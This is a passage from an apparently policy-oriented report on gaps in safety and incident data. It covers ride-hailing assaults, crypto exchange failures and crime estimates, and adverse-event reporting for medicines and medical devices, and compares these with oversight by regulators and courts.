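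The larger number came out because passengers who said that Uber drivers had assaulted them sued the company. Courts grouped their many cases together, and their lawyers could then obtain Uber's internal data through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. This supports Thierer's view that courts can deal with harm after it happens, but it also shows how slowly they may bring out the facts. When the public learned of the total, the newest reports in it were more than two and a half years old, the oldest were more than eight, and the records were still under seal.

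Courts sometimes reject such secrecy. In 2015 a federal judge in San Francisco examined nine documents that Uber wanted to keep confidential and ordered their release with few or no redactions. He called one of Uber's claims "seriously misleading". But plaintiffs' lawyers told San Francisco Public Press that they usually accept confidentiality orders, because a challenge costs money and their first duty is to their client.

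### What GAO could find

No federal law requires anyone to collect data on assaults in ride-hailing vehicles or taxis. After a man posing as a ride-hailing driver murdered a passenger, Sami Josephson, in 2019, Congress passed Sami's Law, which directs GAO to study the subject every two years.

GAO's *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety* (2024) examined 11 federal databases. Six had relevant data, mostly about drivers rather than passengers, and three had usable figures for 2019 or 2020. One of these figures was a count of 19 ride-hailing and taxi workers killed in assaults in 2019. Uber, Lyft and HopSkipDrive, a smaller company that mainly carries children, had publicly reported about 4,600 serious sexual assaults for that year. GAO concluded that the available data could not fully describe the problem. An earlier GAO review had found that four federal agencies used 23 different terms for sexual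 violence, which made it hard to combine their figures.

The second study, in July 2026, found slightly more data and the same basic problem.

| Source | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National crime survey, 2019–2024 | About 44,400 non-fatal violent crimes against taxi drivers at work | Passengers |
| Federal workplace injury survey, 2023–2024 | About 20 violent injuries to taxi and ride-hailing drivers that led to time off | Self-employed drivers, who are the majority |
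| Los Angeles police, 2021–2023 | 424 assaults | Assaults by taxi drivers, and cases that officers did not tag |
| Chicago police, 2023–2025 | 109 assaults | Cases that officers did not tag |
| Uber, Lyft and HopSkipDrive, 2021–2022 | 52 deaths and 4,469 serious sexual assaults | Non-fatal physical assaults |

GAO also asked eight companies for unpublished data. Uber, Lyft and HopSkipDrive declined, though Lyft published its additional categories during the study. Uber said it first had to finish checking its data and would publish its next safety report by the end of 2026. As of June, none of the three had published assault numbers for 2023 to 2025. Congress had told the agency to report on these assaults but had not required the companies to answer GAO's questions.

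The most important omission is probably non-fatal physical assault, which none of the companies reports. Police in Los Angeles recorded 344 physical assaults in which a ride-hailing driver was the victim or suspect, and 51 sexual assaults. In Chicago the figures were 85 and 10. Victims often do not report sexual assault to the police, so the true ratio of physical to sexual assaults is surely lower. Physical violence still seems to be common, and company reports omit nearly all of it. In Los Angeles, drivers were the victims far more often than the suspects.

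Police records are also incomplete, because officers in Chicago and Los Angeles decide whether to mark a case as related to ride-hailing and can leave the field blank. Chicago had tracked crimes involving taxis since 1999 but began tracking those involving ride-hailing only in 2023, about a decade after the companies started spreading across the country. Los Angeles changed its system in 2024, and the public version no longer identifies ride-hailing cases.

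Taxi companies' answers to GAO suggest that taxis were no better documented than ride-hailing, even though cities had licensed them for decades. Madison Taxi, Yellow Cab of Chicago and Hitch, a small ride-hailing company, kept incident records but had no database that sorted them. None of the four taxi companies published its data. zTrip, which operates in 39 cities, told GAO of 17 verified physical assaults and three sexual assaults in five years. Yellow Cab of Los Angeles had five physical assaults and no sexual assaults in 2024 and 2025.

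Those low numbers could mean that taxis are safer, that they carry far fewer people, or that fewer victims complain. A passenger who hails a cab on the street may not know which company to call, while an Uber passenger has the driver's name and a complaint button on her phone. GAO did not have comparable trip counts for the two industries, so its figures do not show which is safer. Taxi licensing had often focused on fares, vehicles and background checks, and did not automatically produce a record of assaults.

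### Licences in New York and London

New York City used its licensing power to get trip data early. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses drivers, vehicles and the bases that dispatch them. When Uber refused to hand over trip records, an administrative judge suspended five of its six bases in January 2015, and the company then supplied the data. The city later added the time and place of each drop-off, which it needed to enforce limits on drivers' working hours. California had similar information in its reports, but SFCTA noted that it had taken no public action on long shifts. Since 2019 New York has required companies that dispatch more than 10,000 trips a day to hold a special licence, and it publishes trip records with personal details removed.

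New York's trip records thus solved the exposure problem that California is still arguing about, but they do not include assault complaints. GAO included the city in its 2024 study and still found no complete account of violence against passengers and drivers.

In September 2017 London's regulator, Transport for London, refused to renew Uber's operating licence, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes. Earlier that year a Metropolitan Police inspector had complained that Uber reported drivers' offences to the police too slowly or not at all. He wrote that one driver stayed on the platform after a passenger accused him of sexual assault, and went on to attack another woman.

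Uber appealed and kept operating in the meantime. At the hearing in June 2018, it accepted that the refusal had been justified and described the changes it had made, which included reporting serious crimes directly to the police. A magistrate gave it a 15-month licence instead of the usual five years, on conditions that included regular independent audits. In November 2019, Transport for London refused renewal again after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber won a new licence in court in 2020.

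California's commission could also suspend a permit, and its judge threatened to do so in the assault case. But London's short licence meant that Uber had to show every year or two that it was reporting properly, or risk losing one of its largest markets. In California, the companies could keep operating while they appealed over reports from several years earlier.

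## Did public blockchains make up for missing reports on crypto?

Public blockchains made up for some of the missing reports. They gave outsiders a record of transfers that no company could redact, whereas Uber and Lyft had redacted their filings. But they did not show who owned the coins or what a company owed its customers.

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, started in January 2009 without anyone's approval. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger of transfers that thousands of computers copy and keep up to date. Each entry lists the addresses that sent and received coins, the amounts, and roughly when the network confirmed the transfer. An address is a string of characters that anybody can create without giving a name. The blockchain records a transfer even if nobody reports it, because coins can't move on the blockchain without leaving an entry.

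Many people hold their coins through an exchange, a company that swaps crypto for dollars or other currencies. Suppose a customer sends one bitcoin to an exchange, sells it, buys it back and withdraws it a month later. The blockchain records the deposit and the withdrawal. The two trades and the customer's balance, which is a promise to pay, exist only in the exchange's database. If the exchange lends or loses the coin in the meantime, an outsider sees at most a transfer between two unnamed addresses.

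### Testing Mt. Gox's explanation

Mt. Gox, a company in Tokyo, was the largest bitcoin exchange for years. It stopped bitcoin withdrawals on 7 February 2014 and announced three weeks later that it would file for bankruptcy. It said it had lost more than 850,000 bitcoins. About 750,000 of them belonged to customers and were worth some $620 million.

The exchange blamed a known weakness called transaction malleability. Bitcoin software identified each transfer by a code computed from its contents, including the digital signature that authorised it. Anyone could rewrite that signature in another valid form, just as 7 can be written as 07. This changed the code but not the amount or recipient.

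A thief could ask Mt. Gox for a withdrawal, catch the transfer as it spread through the network, and send out an altered copy with a different transaction ID. Only one version could enter the blockchain. If the altered copy did, the thief received the coins, but Mt. Gox would search for the original ID, conclude that the payment had failed, and credit the account again.

Decker and Wattenhofer (2014) tested this account in *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox*. The two ETH Zurich researchers had been recording Bitcoin traffic since January 2013 through connections to about a fifth of the computers they could have reached. To find altered copies of transfers, they removed the signatures and grouped the transfers that were then identical. They found 35,202 suspected attacks involving 302,700 bitcoins, little more than a third of what Mt. Gox had lost. Most of the attacks also came too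 late to have caused the loss.

| Period | Suspected attacks | Bitcoins involved |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 7 February 2014, before withdrawals stopped | 421 | 1,812 |
| 8–9 February, after withdrawals stopped | 1,062 | 5,470 |
| 10–11 February, as Mt. Gox blamed malleability | 25,752 | 286,076 |

Only the 421 attacks in the first period could have contributed to Mt. Gox's loss. Across the whole sample, the altered version of the transaction was confirmed about a fifth of the time. Applying that rate to the early attacks, Decker and Wattenhofer calculated that thieves could have taken only 386 bitcoins. The rate comes mostly from the February copycats, who may have been less skilled than earlier thieves, but even if every early attack had succeeded and had targeted Mt. Gox, together they would explain only 0.2 per cent of the loss.

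No regulator could have checked Uber's explanation of a safety problem this way. But the decisive evidence came from network traffic that two academics had saved and everyone else had discarded, not from the blockchain. Once the network confirms one version of a payment, its computers discard the other, and the attack leaves no trace. The test could not cover attacks before January 2013.

Kim Nilsson, a software engineer in Tokyo, led an investigation that matched the blockchain against leaked Mt. Gox records. He concluded in 2015 that thieves had been draining the exchange since late 2011. In 2023 US prosecutors charged two Russian men with stealing about 647,000 bitcoins from it, starting in September 2011. Much of the theft had therefore been on a public ledger for more than two years before the exchange collapsed. But without the company's records, nobody could distinguish the thefts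 from customer withdrawals or Mt. Gox moving its own coins.

### Counting failures from outside

The first systematic study of exchange failures relied more on websites than on the blockchain. In *Beware the Middleman*, Moore and Christin followed 40 bitcoin exchanges until January 2013. They took trading volumes from a price-tracking site, treated an exchange as closed if it had made no trade for two weeks, and searched Bitcoin forums and a wiki for reports of hacks. Eighteen exchanges had closed and nine had suffered a security breach. They found evidence about repayment for only 11 of the closed exchanges, of which six claimed to have repaid their customers and five had not.

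Each doubling of an exchange's daily trading volume was associated with an estimated 16 per cent lower risk of closure but 67 per cent higher odds of a breach. The higher odds of a breach may partly reflect publicity, since a hack at a large exchange leaves more victims to post about it.

In this model, Mt. Gox was one of the safer exchanges, with about half the baseline risk of closing. Mt. Gox failed thirteen months after the data ended, and if the prosecutors are right, thieves had already been stealing coins from it for more than a year when Moore and Christin collected their figures. Trading volume was a sensible thing to measure, but they had no data on whether an exchange still held its customers' coins.

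Closures remained common as the industry grew. Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, counted 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022, and 40 per cent of them shut down.

A blockchain should be a better record of decentralised finance, or DeFi. DeFi services lend and trade crypto through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, so the rules and most of the balances are public. In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) analysed 181 DeFi incidents on two blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. They included accidents as well as attacks, and classified each case by its cause and by the part of the system that failed.

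The ledger allowed checks that would be impossible with most incident reports. Zhou and colleagues compared reported losses with the actual transfers where they could, and dropped sources that had the amount wrong. In 103 of the attacks, the thief needed more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to intervene. The most frequent type of incident, with 28 cases, was manipulation of the on-chain prices a service relied on, yet few of the academic papers the team reviewed covered it.

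But the team took these incidents from three public lists, not from the blockchain itself, and none of the lists explained how it gathered cases. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021), an earlier study of 20 attacks, started from web searches for phrases such as "defi hack", then used the blockchain to help classify the attacks and establish the losses. A blockchain entry doesn't show whether a transfer was a theft, so someone must first notice the crime and publicise it. Both studies could easily have missed attacks on services with few users.

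DeFi has a public measure of exposure, the value of the crypto that people have deposited in each service. Incidents rose from 3.1 a month in 2020 to 8.5 a month in early 2022, but deposits also surged, to a peak of $253 billion in December 2021, so the incident count alone is no evidence that DeFi became more dangerous.

### The hole in FTX's accounts

FTX was one of the world's largest crypto exchanges when it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. Much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that also belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Gary Wang, his co-founder, later testified that he had changed FTX's software to let Alameda's account balance fall below zero, which ordinary customers' balances could not do. Some customers had wired dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX had credited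 those customers' FTX balances in its own database.

The negative balance was in a private database and the dollars moved through banks, so none of this had to appear on a blockchain. John Ray, who ran FTX during the bankruptcy, wrote in 2024 that he had found only 105 bitcoins on the main exchange, although customers were entitled to almost 100,000. Someone who knew all of FTX's addresses could have counted the 105 bitcoins, but only FTX knew how many it owed customers.

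The public ledger contained hints of trouble at FTX, but the run on the exchange began with a leak. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's private balance sheet. After customers began to rush for their money, Lucas Nuzzi of the data firm Coin Metrics pointed to a September transfer of FTX's own token, worth more than $4 billion, and suggested that FTX had rescued Alameda months before. By then the transfer had been public for about six weeks.

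The blockchain was far more useful for detecting another crime at FTX. Within a day of the bankruptcy filing, thieves took more than $400 million in crypto from the company, and outside analysts saw the coins leave almost at once.

Several exchanges responded to the collapse by publishing "proof of reserves". To be solvent, an exchange needs assets A at least as large as what it owes its customers, L. It can demonstrate A by disclosing its addresses and showing that it controls them, although it may have borrowed the coins for the day. For L, some exchanges publish a total in a form that lets each customer check that it includes their own balance. If an exchange leaves out a share f of its accounts, and n customers chosen at random check theirs, the chance that none of them finds a balance missing is:

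(1 − f)ⁿ

If an exchange leaves 1 per cent of customer accounts out of its reported debts, the chance that nobody finds a missing account is 37 per cent when 100 customers check and under 1 per cent when 500 do. But customers who check are not a random sample, and a dishonest exchange would leave out accounts that nobody had opened in years. Customer checks also miss other debts, such as bank loans, so they provide some assurance but much less than an audit.

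Financial authorities had noticed the gaps in crypto data before FTX failed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned in February 2022 that these gaps made it hard to judge the risks from crypto. In October 2022, less than six weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of the main financial regulators, called for a government-wide approach to crypto data. In July 2023 the Financial Stability Board recommended that authorities require crypto companies to keep and report data, and that regulators have access to it.

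There was no direct measure of how much ordinary people had lost on crypto. In early 2023, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, estimated the losses from downloads of exchange apps and the price of bitcoin, assuming that each new user bought $100 of bitcoin a month. They concluded that most users in nearly every country they studied had probably lost money. The assumption is crude, but the economists didn't have the exchanges' records of actual purchases.

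### Why the estimates disagree

Most figures for crypto crime come from companies that trace coins for banks and governments, of which the two best known are Chainalysis and TRM Labs. This section gives their figures for 2025 alongside the latest totals from the FBI's internet crime complaint centre.

| Figure for 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, all illicit activity | At least $154 billion | Crypto received worldwide by addresses it links to crime or sanctions |
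| TRM Labs, all illicit activity | $158 billion | The same idea, with its own list of addresses |
| Chainalysis, scams | $14 billion found, over $17 billion projected | Payments to scammers worldwide |
| Chainalysis, thefts | Over $3.4 billion | Crypto stolen from companies and individuals worldwide |
| FBI, crypto complaints | $11.4 billion | Losses that victims stated in 181,565 complaints |

Losses make up a minority of the broadest totals for illicit crypto. In *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, Torpey reported that the rise in Chainalysis's figure came largely from sanctioned entities, whose receipts grew by 694 per cent in a year. If a sanctioned company takes payment in crypto for a cargo of oil, the payment counts as illicit even though nobody has lost money.

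The theft figure is firmer because the victims are often companies that cannot hide a large loss for long. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* gives the total, and Fortune (2025) reported that three hacks made up more than two-thirds of it. The largest took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February, and the FBI soon attributed it to North Korea. Chainalysis also counted 158,000 thefts from personal wallets. The dollar total therefore depends on whether a few very large thefts happen that year, even though nearly all incidents are small.

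A tracing firm starts with addresses it has linked to crime, for example through a victim's complaint, a court case or a payment from a known scammer. It then looks for others under the same control. In simplified form, its estimate for year *y*, made at time *t*, is:

V(y, t) = total received in year *y* by all addresses in A(t)

Here A(*t*) is the list of addresses that the firm has linked to crime by time *t*. The 2023 transfers are fixed on the blockchain, but the list keeps growing, and so does the estimate for 2023.

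| Estimate | As first published | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2022 | $20.6 billion | $39.6 billion | +92% |
| Chainalysis, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | +90% |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | +40% |
| TRM Labs, 2023 | $34.8 billion | Over $58 billion | At least +67% |

These revisions are large enough to reverse a trend. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) gave a lower figure for 2024 than for 2023, so a legislator who read only the headline number would have thought that crime was falling. But the company warned that 2024 would probably be a record once it had found more addresses, and a year later its figure for 2024 had risen by $16 billion.

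Some of the growth also comes from changes in what counts as illicit. Chainalysis's 2022 total rose partly because the company added services in sanctioned countries to its count. TRM Labs cited new sanctions and newly unsealed cases among its reasons for revising its figures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. So an upward revision can mean that investigators found more crime or that a government sanctioned a company.

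The near-agreement between $154 billion and $158 billion is less reassuring than it looks, because the two firms read the same public ledgers and still differed about sixfold on a major category. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website quotes both firms on how much Chinese money-laundering networks processed in 2025. Chainalysis put the amount at over $16 billion, and TRM Labs at over $100 billion. The firms may define the networks differently or count the same coins at different stages.

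Outsiders cannot easily settle such differences because the address lists are commercial property. Both firms sell tracing services, so they benefit when crypto crime looks large and traceable. Their methods have faced one serious test in court, when US prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running a service that disguised the origin of bitcoins. A Chainalysis investigator testified in 2023 that she knew of no scientific study of the error rate of the company's software. The judge admitted the evidence anyway, and a jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, treats the firms' totals as "directional rather than definitive", which seems right.

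Exposure is also hard to measure on a blockchain. The illicit share is illicit transfers divided by all transfers, but that total includes coins people move between their own addresses. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* describes a new denominator limited to "economically meaningful activity". This is a better measure, but the new share is comparable with those in earlier reports only if the firm has recalculated them.

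### Complaints against the ledger

The FBI's figures come from people who say they lost money, so they record that the sender was deceived, which a ledger can't show. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows that complaints of all kinds passed one million in 2025, twenty times the number in 2001. Complaints involving crypto made up 18 per cent of the total but 54 per cent of the reported losses, according to figures in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The average reported loss per crypto complaint was about $62,600.

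The FBI total looks too large compared with the tracing estimate for scams. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) told a Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis that scammers had taken $17 billion worldwide in 2025. The company had found $14 billion of this and expected to find the rest later. If the FBI's $11.4 billion consisted entirely of scams on Americans, Americans would account for about 80 per cent of the worldwide losses Chainalysis had found.

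That share is hard to believe, given how many scams target people in Asia and Europe. It is high partly because the FBI counts any complaint that involves crypto, including some that are not scams. Victims may also report fictitious profits shown on a fake investment site as losses, and, as with the cybercrime surveys, the exaggerations do not cancel out. But many victims never complain to the FBI, which lowers its total. Most likely, tracing firms miss a large share of scam payments, at least in the first year.

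Complaints can also include details that a blockchain lacks. The FBI (2026) counted more than 13,400 complaints in 2025 about crypto kiosks, machines that turn cash into coins, with losses of over $388 million. More than half of these complaints involved people over 50. A regulator could use this information to set limits on kiosks, whereas the blockchain would show only that coins had moved from a kiosk company's address to another one.

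The two records would be most useful if combined. The FBI asks victims for the addresses they paid. If it matched those against a tracing firm's list and published the overlap, outsiders could estimate how many scam addresses are missing from both, as with the police and insurance lists of crashes. This would be the first real measure of the missing addresses, though it would probably be too low because tracing firms learn of some addresses from victims' complaints.

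### What reporting rules have added

New York tried early on to collect the private company records that blockchains don't show. Its BitLicense, in force since June 2015, requires most companies that hold or exchange crypto for New Yorkers to get a licence from the state's Department of Financial Services. Licensees must file financial statements every quarter and an audited set every year, and must tell the department immediately when they discover that they have broken a relevant law. They must also hold the same type and amount of crypto that they owe to customers, and figures for what was held and owed were missing for Mt. Gox and FTX.

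The rule gave the department more information about the companies it licensed, but not about the others. Kraken, a large exchange, left the state in 2015 rather than apply. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and never held a BitLicense. A licence also didn't guarantee that a company examined its own data. In January 2023 the department penalised Coinbase, the largest US exchange, after finding that it had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. Coinbase agreed to pay $50 million and spend another $50 million on compliance. The department publishes such orders but no regular count of licensees' incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether licensed exchanges lose less of their customers' money than unlicensed ones.

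The European Union has gone further on incident reporting. Since 17 January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies, including authorised crypto firms, to report major technology failures and attacks. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report must follow within 72 hours, and a final report giving the cause within another month.

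The first results came out in June 2026. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per company subject to the law. Banks and payment firms accounted for more than three-quarters of them. Crypto and seven other sectors together accounted for the rest, fewer than 850. Of the crypto incidents that affected customers, only a third affected more than 1,000 of them.

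The incident count under DORA is weak evidence that European crypto firms had a safe year. DORA applies to crypto firms authorised under the EU's new crypto law, but member states could let existing firms operate without that authorisation until July 2026. Banks and payment companies also had more practice at reporting, having filed similar reports since 2018. The European Supervisory Authorities warn that the number of incidents does not measure risk.

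The first year's data also had gaps, duplicates and errors. The analysis leaves out the roughly 15 per cent of notified incidents that had no final report by the cut-off date. Each company affected by a shared failure files its own report, so a breakdown in the European payment system in February 2025 appears many times. Nearly 40 per cent of reports listed no cost, perhaps because firms did not count staff time. Some companies entered a date where the form asked how much money they had recovered. Automated checks due in 2026 should catch errors like this.

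A more basic limit is that DORA defines incidents as events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromise its computer systems. That definition would have covered the theft from FTX on the night of its bankruptcy, but not the $8 billion shortfall, because the people running the company had arranged it and the software worked as they intended. The EU's crypto law deals with that danger separately, by requiring firms to keep customers' assets apart from their own.

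In the United States, crypto exchanges have had to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury since 2013, but those reports are confidential and mostly concern what customers do. Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The public can already see on the blockchain how many tokens an issuer has to redeem, but not the assets that back them. The Act requires issuers to publish the make-up of their reserves every month and have an accounting firm examine the figures. Those duties take effect by 18 January 2027.

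A second bill, the Clarity Act, covers exchanges. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025, but Nam (2026) reports in *This bill could reshape crypto in America* that it suffered a defeat in the Senate on 15 September 2026. *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 22 October, after senators voted 49 to 50 on a motion to take it up. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a supporter, accused Democrats of rejecting standards for how exchanges hold customers' funds, but the vote was procedural and the Senate had not decided on those standards separately.

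## Did industries that need approval keep better records?

Industries that need approval kept larger records than the four permissionless ones, but their records were not consistently better. Poor data on drones or ride-hailing does not prove that the lack of approval was to blame, since licensed taxi companies documented assaults no better than Uber did. Medicines, medical devices and aviation are a stronger test because US regulators have required approval in all three for decades and have had time to build reporting systems around it.

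### One reaction in seventeen

A new medicine normally reaches American patients only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed clinical trials. A trial compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not, which gives the regulator a baseline. If 3 per cent of patients on a drug have heart attacks and 2 per cent of those on a placebo do, the drug probably caused about a third of the heart attacks among the patients who took it. A doctor who sees a single patient have a heart attack while on the drug can't tell whether the drug caused it.

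Even so, drug trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 3 divided by the number of patients).

After a drug is approved, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that the drug has caused harm tells the FDA or the manufacturer. For most medicines these reports are voluntary, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious reaction missing from the drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days.

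Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies looked for adverse reactions in hospitals and general practices and checked how many had been reported. Across 43 estimates, a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

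People often misquote the median of 94 per cent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, for example, describes underreporting "as high as 94%", although half of the estimates were at least that high. Anyone correcting a count of reports needs the range more than the median, because 100 reports represent about 560 reactions at 82 per cent underreporting and 5,000 at 98 per cent. The studies also used different methods, and some counted mild, familiar reactions that regulators have little need to see reported again.

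Serious drug reactions go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach, is often fatal and hard to overlook. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent. Staff at one Australian centre reported about 72 per cent of severe skin reactions to drugs, so a low rate isn't inevitable.

A Finnish survey suggests that adverse drug reactions go unreported partly because health professionals don't notice them. Noticing is the *d* in R = E × h × d × p. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 50 of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. But of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had suspected one. Some may have overstated their willingness to report, but a duty to report would not have produced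 reports from those who had recognised no reactions.

These figures are no better than those for the early internet, where Howard estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of incidents in 1995 were reported to CERT/CC. He based this on a single university, so the comparison is rough, but CERT/CC, a voluntary help desk with no legal powers, may have missed about the same share as the reporting systems for medicines, which are among the world's most closely regulated products.

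Regulators can still learn from such an incomplete record by comparing reports with one another. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / A) ÷ (b / B)

Here *a* is the number of reports of one reaction to one drug, and A is the number of all reports about that drug. The same counts for all other drugs are *b* and B. Suppose 20 of 500 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (4 per cent), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (1 per cent). The ratio is 4, which is a reason to investigate. If doctors report only 6 per cent of every kind of reaction, the missing reports cancel out and the ratio is still 4. But if a news story triples the reports of liver failure for that drug alone, the ratio rises to about 11 even though the drug has harmed no more people.

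The method needs a consistent taxonomy, which medicines have in MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms. It does not need exposure data, but it can't produce a rate of harm. When the FDA began merging its separate databases into one Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) in March 2026, it warned users that the reports were unverified and that they could not calculate incidence rates from them, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system*. The new system is easier to search, but its launch did not change what companies must submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

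### Ten thousand stapler reports

Medical device approval often provides much less baseline evidence. Makers of most moderate-risk devices only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Companies may have given the FDA unpublished test results, but doctors can't use those as a baseline.

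Stricter review also has limits. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade later had serious recalls. Researchers found no consistent features that could have identified these devices beforehand, so the FDA depends on reports made after devices are sold.

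Those reports go to a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may report if they wish. These rules cover near misses far better than the drone rules do, and about two-thirds of recent reports concern malfunctions. But more than 95 per cent of all reports come from manufacturers, as RAPS notes, so there is seldom an independent account of what happened.

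For two decades, many reports never appeared in MAUDE. In the late 1990s, about 15 FDA employees were reviewing thousands of device reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed letting companies send some reports as periodic spreadsheets, so that reviewers could look for new problems or sudden increases. This was a sensible way to save work. The FDA published the list of exempted devices at first, but later stopped.

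Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed in 2019 how large this "alternative summary reporting" programme had become. In 2016, companies filed 84 public reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, and nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions in the hidden database. A surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation searched the public database and found nothing. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA in 2016, said he had never heard of the programme.

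Related exemptions let companies file many injuries as one report. A pelvic mesh maker could file a report that looked like a single injury and attach a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Counts could jump when exemptions ended. Medtronic publicly reported about 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. A reader who didn't know about the exemption could have concluded that the staples had become far more dangerous.

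The FDA closed the programme in June 2019 and released the old data. Companies had filed more than six million reports through it since 1997, under 108 exemptions, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA already had access to the stapler reports, but it began its review of stapler safety soon after journalists described the hidden files. It later tightened its oversight of the devices. The agency said that summary reports had let it work more efficiently without losing information. That may be true of routine malfunctions, but in this case publicity seems to have prompted a review that years of spreadsheet reports had not. Surgeons, hospital buyers and engineers might have noticed the pattern, but they could not see the data.

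Summary reporting continued after 2019 under a replacement programme, which let manufacturers summarise malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device, or 87 per cent of all device types, as Kaiser Health News reported at the time. The FDA also continued to grant unpublished exemptions, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026), an International Consortium of Investigative Journalists article about a new study in *The BMJ*. In 57 per cent of the summary reports, the company had identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11 per cent, it had wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, so anyone adding up the totals would miss nearly 12,000 events.

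### Late reports on the riskiest devices

Medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an adverse event after they learn of it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines 4.43 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
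|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That total includes the reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including 7 per cent of reports of deaths and 13 per cent of reports of injuries.

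Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent of those about low-risk devices. The FDA generally examines high-risk devices most closely before sale, so stricter approval did not guarantee prompter reporting. Risk class may not explain the difference, however, because three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports. Everhart and colleagues also relied on dates that manufacturers supplied and could not count unreported events.

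MAUDE doesn't measure exposure either. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a 2026 study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, notes that the database does not record how many procedures doctors perform, so its figures can't show which catheter is safest. An editorial published with the study of late reports called for more active surveillance using data from routine health care. Those data include patients who received a device and came to no harm, so they can supply the missing denominator, and they don't depend on a manufacturer deciding to file a report.

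The FDA also struggles to handle the information it receives. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA had too few staff to oversee recalls efficiently. The FDA monitors about 200,000 devices, and companies recalled nearly 4,000 between 2020 and 2024. According to ProPublica, FDA employees told GAO that they often could not read the status reports companies sent about their recalls. California's utilities commission, which had a single employee assigned to ride-hailing, had the same trouble.

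### A receipt from NASA

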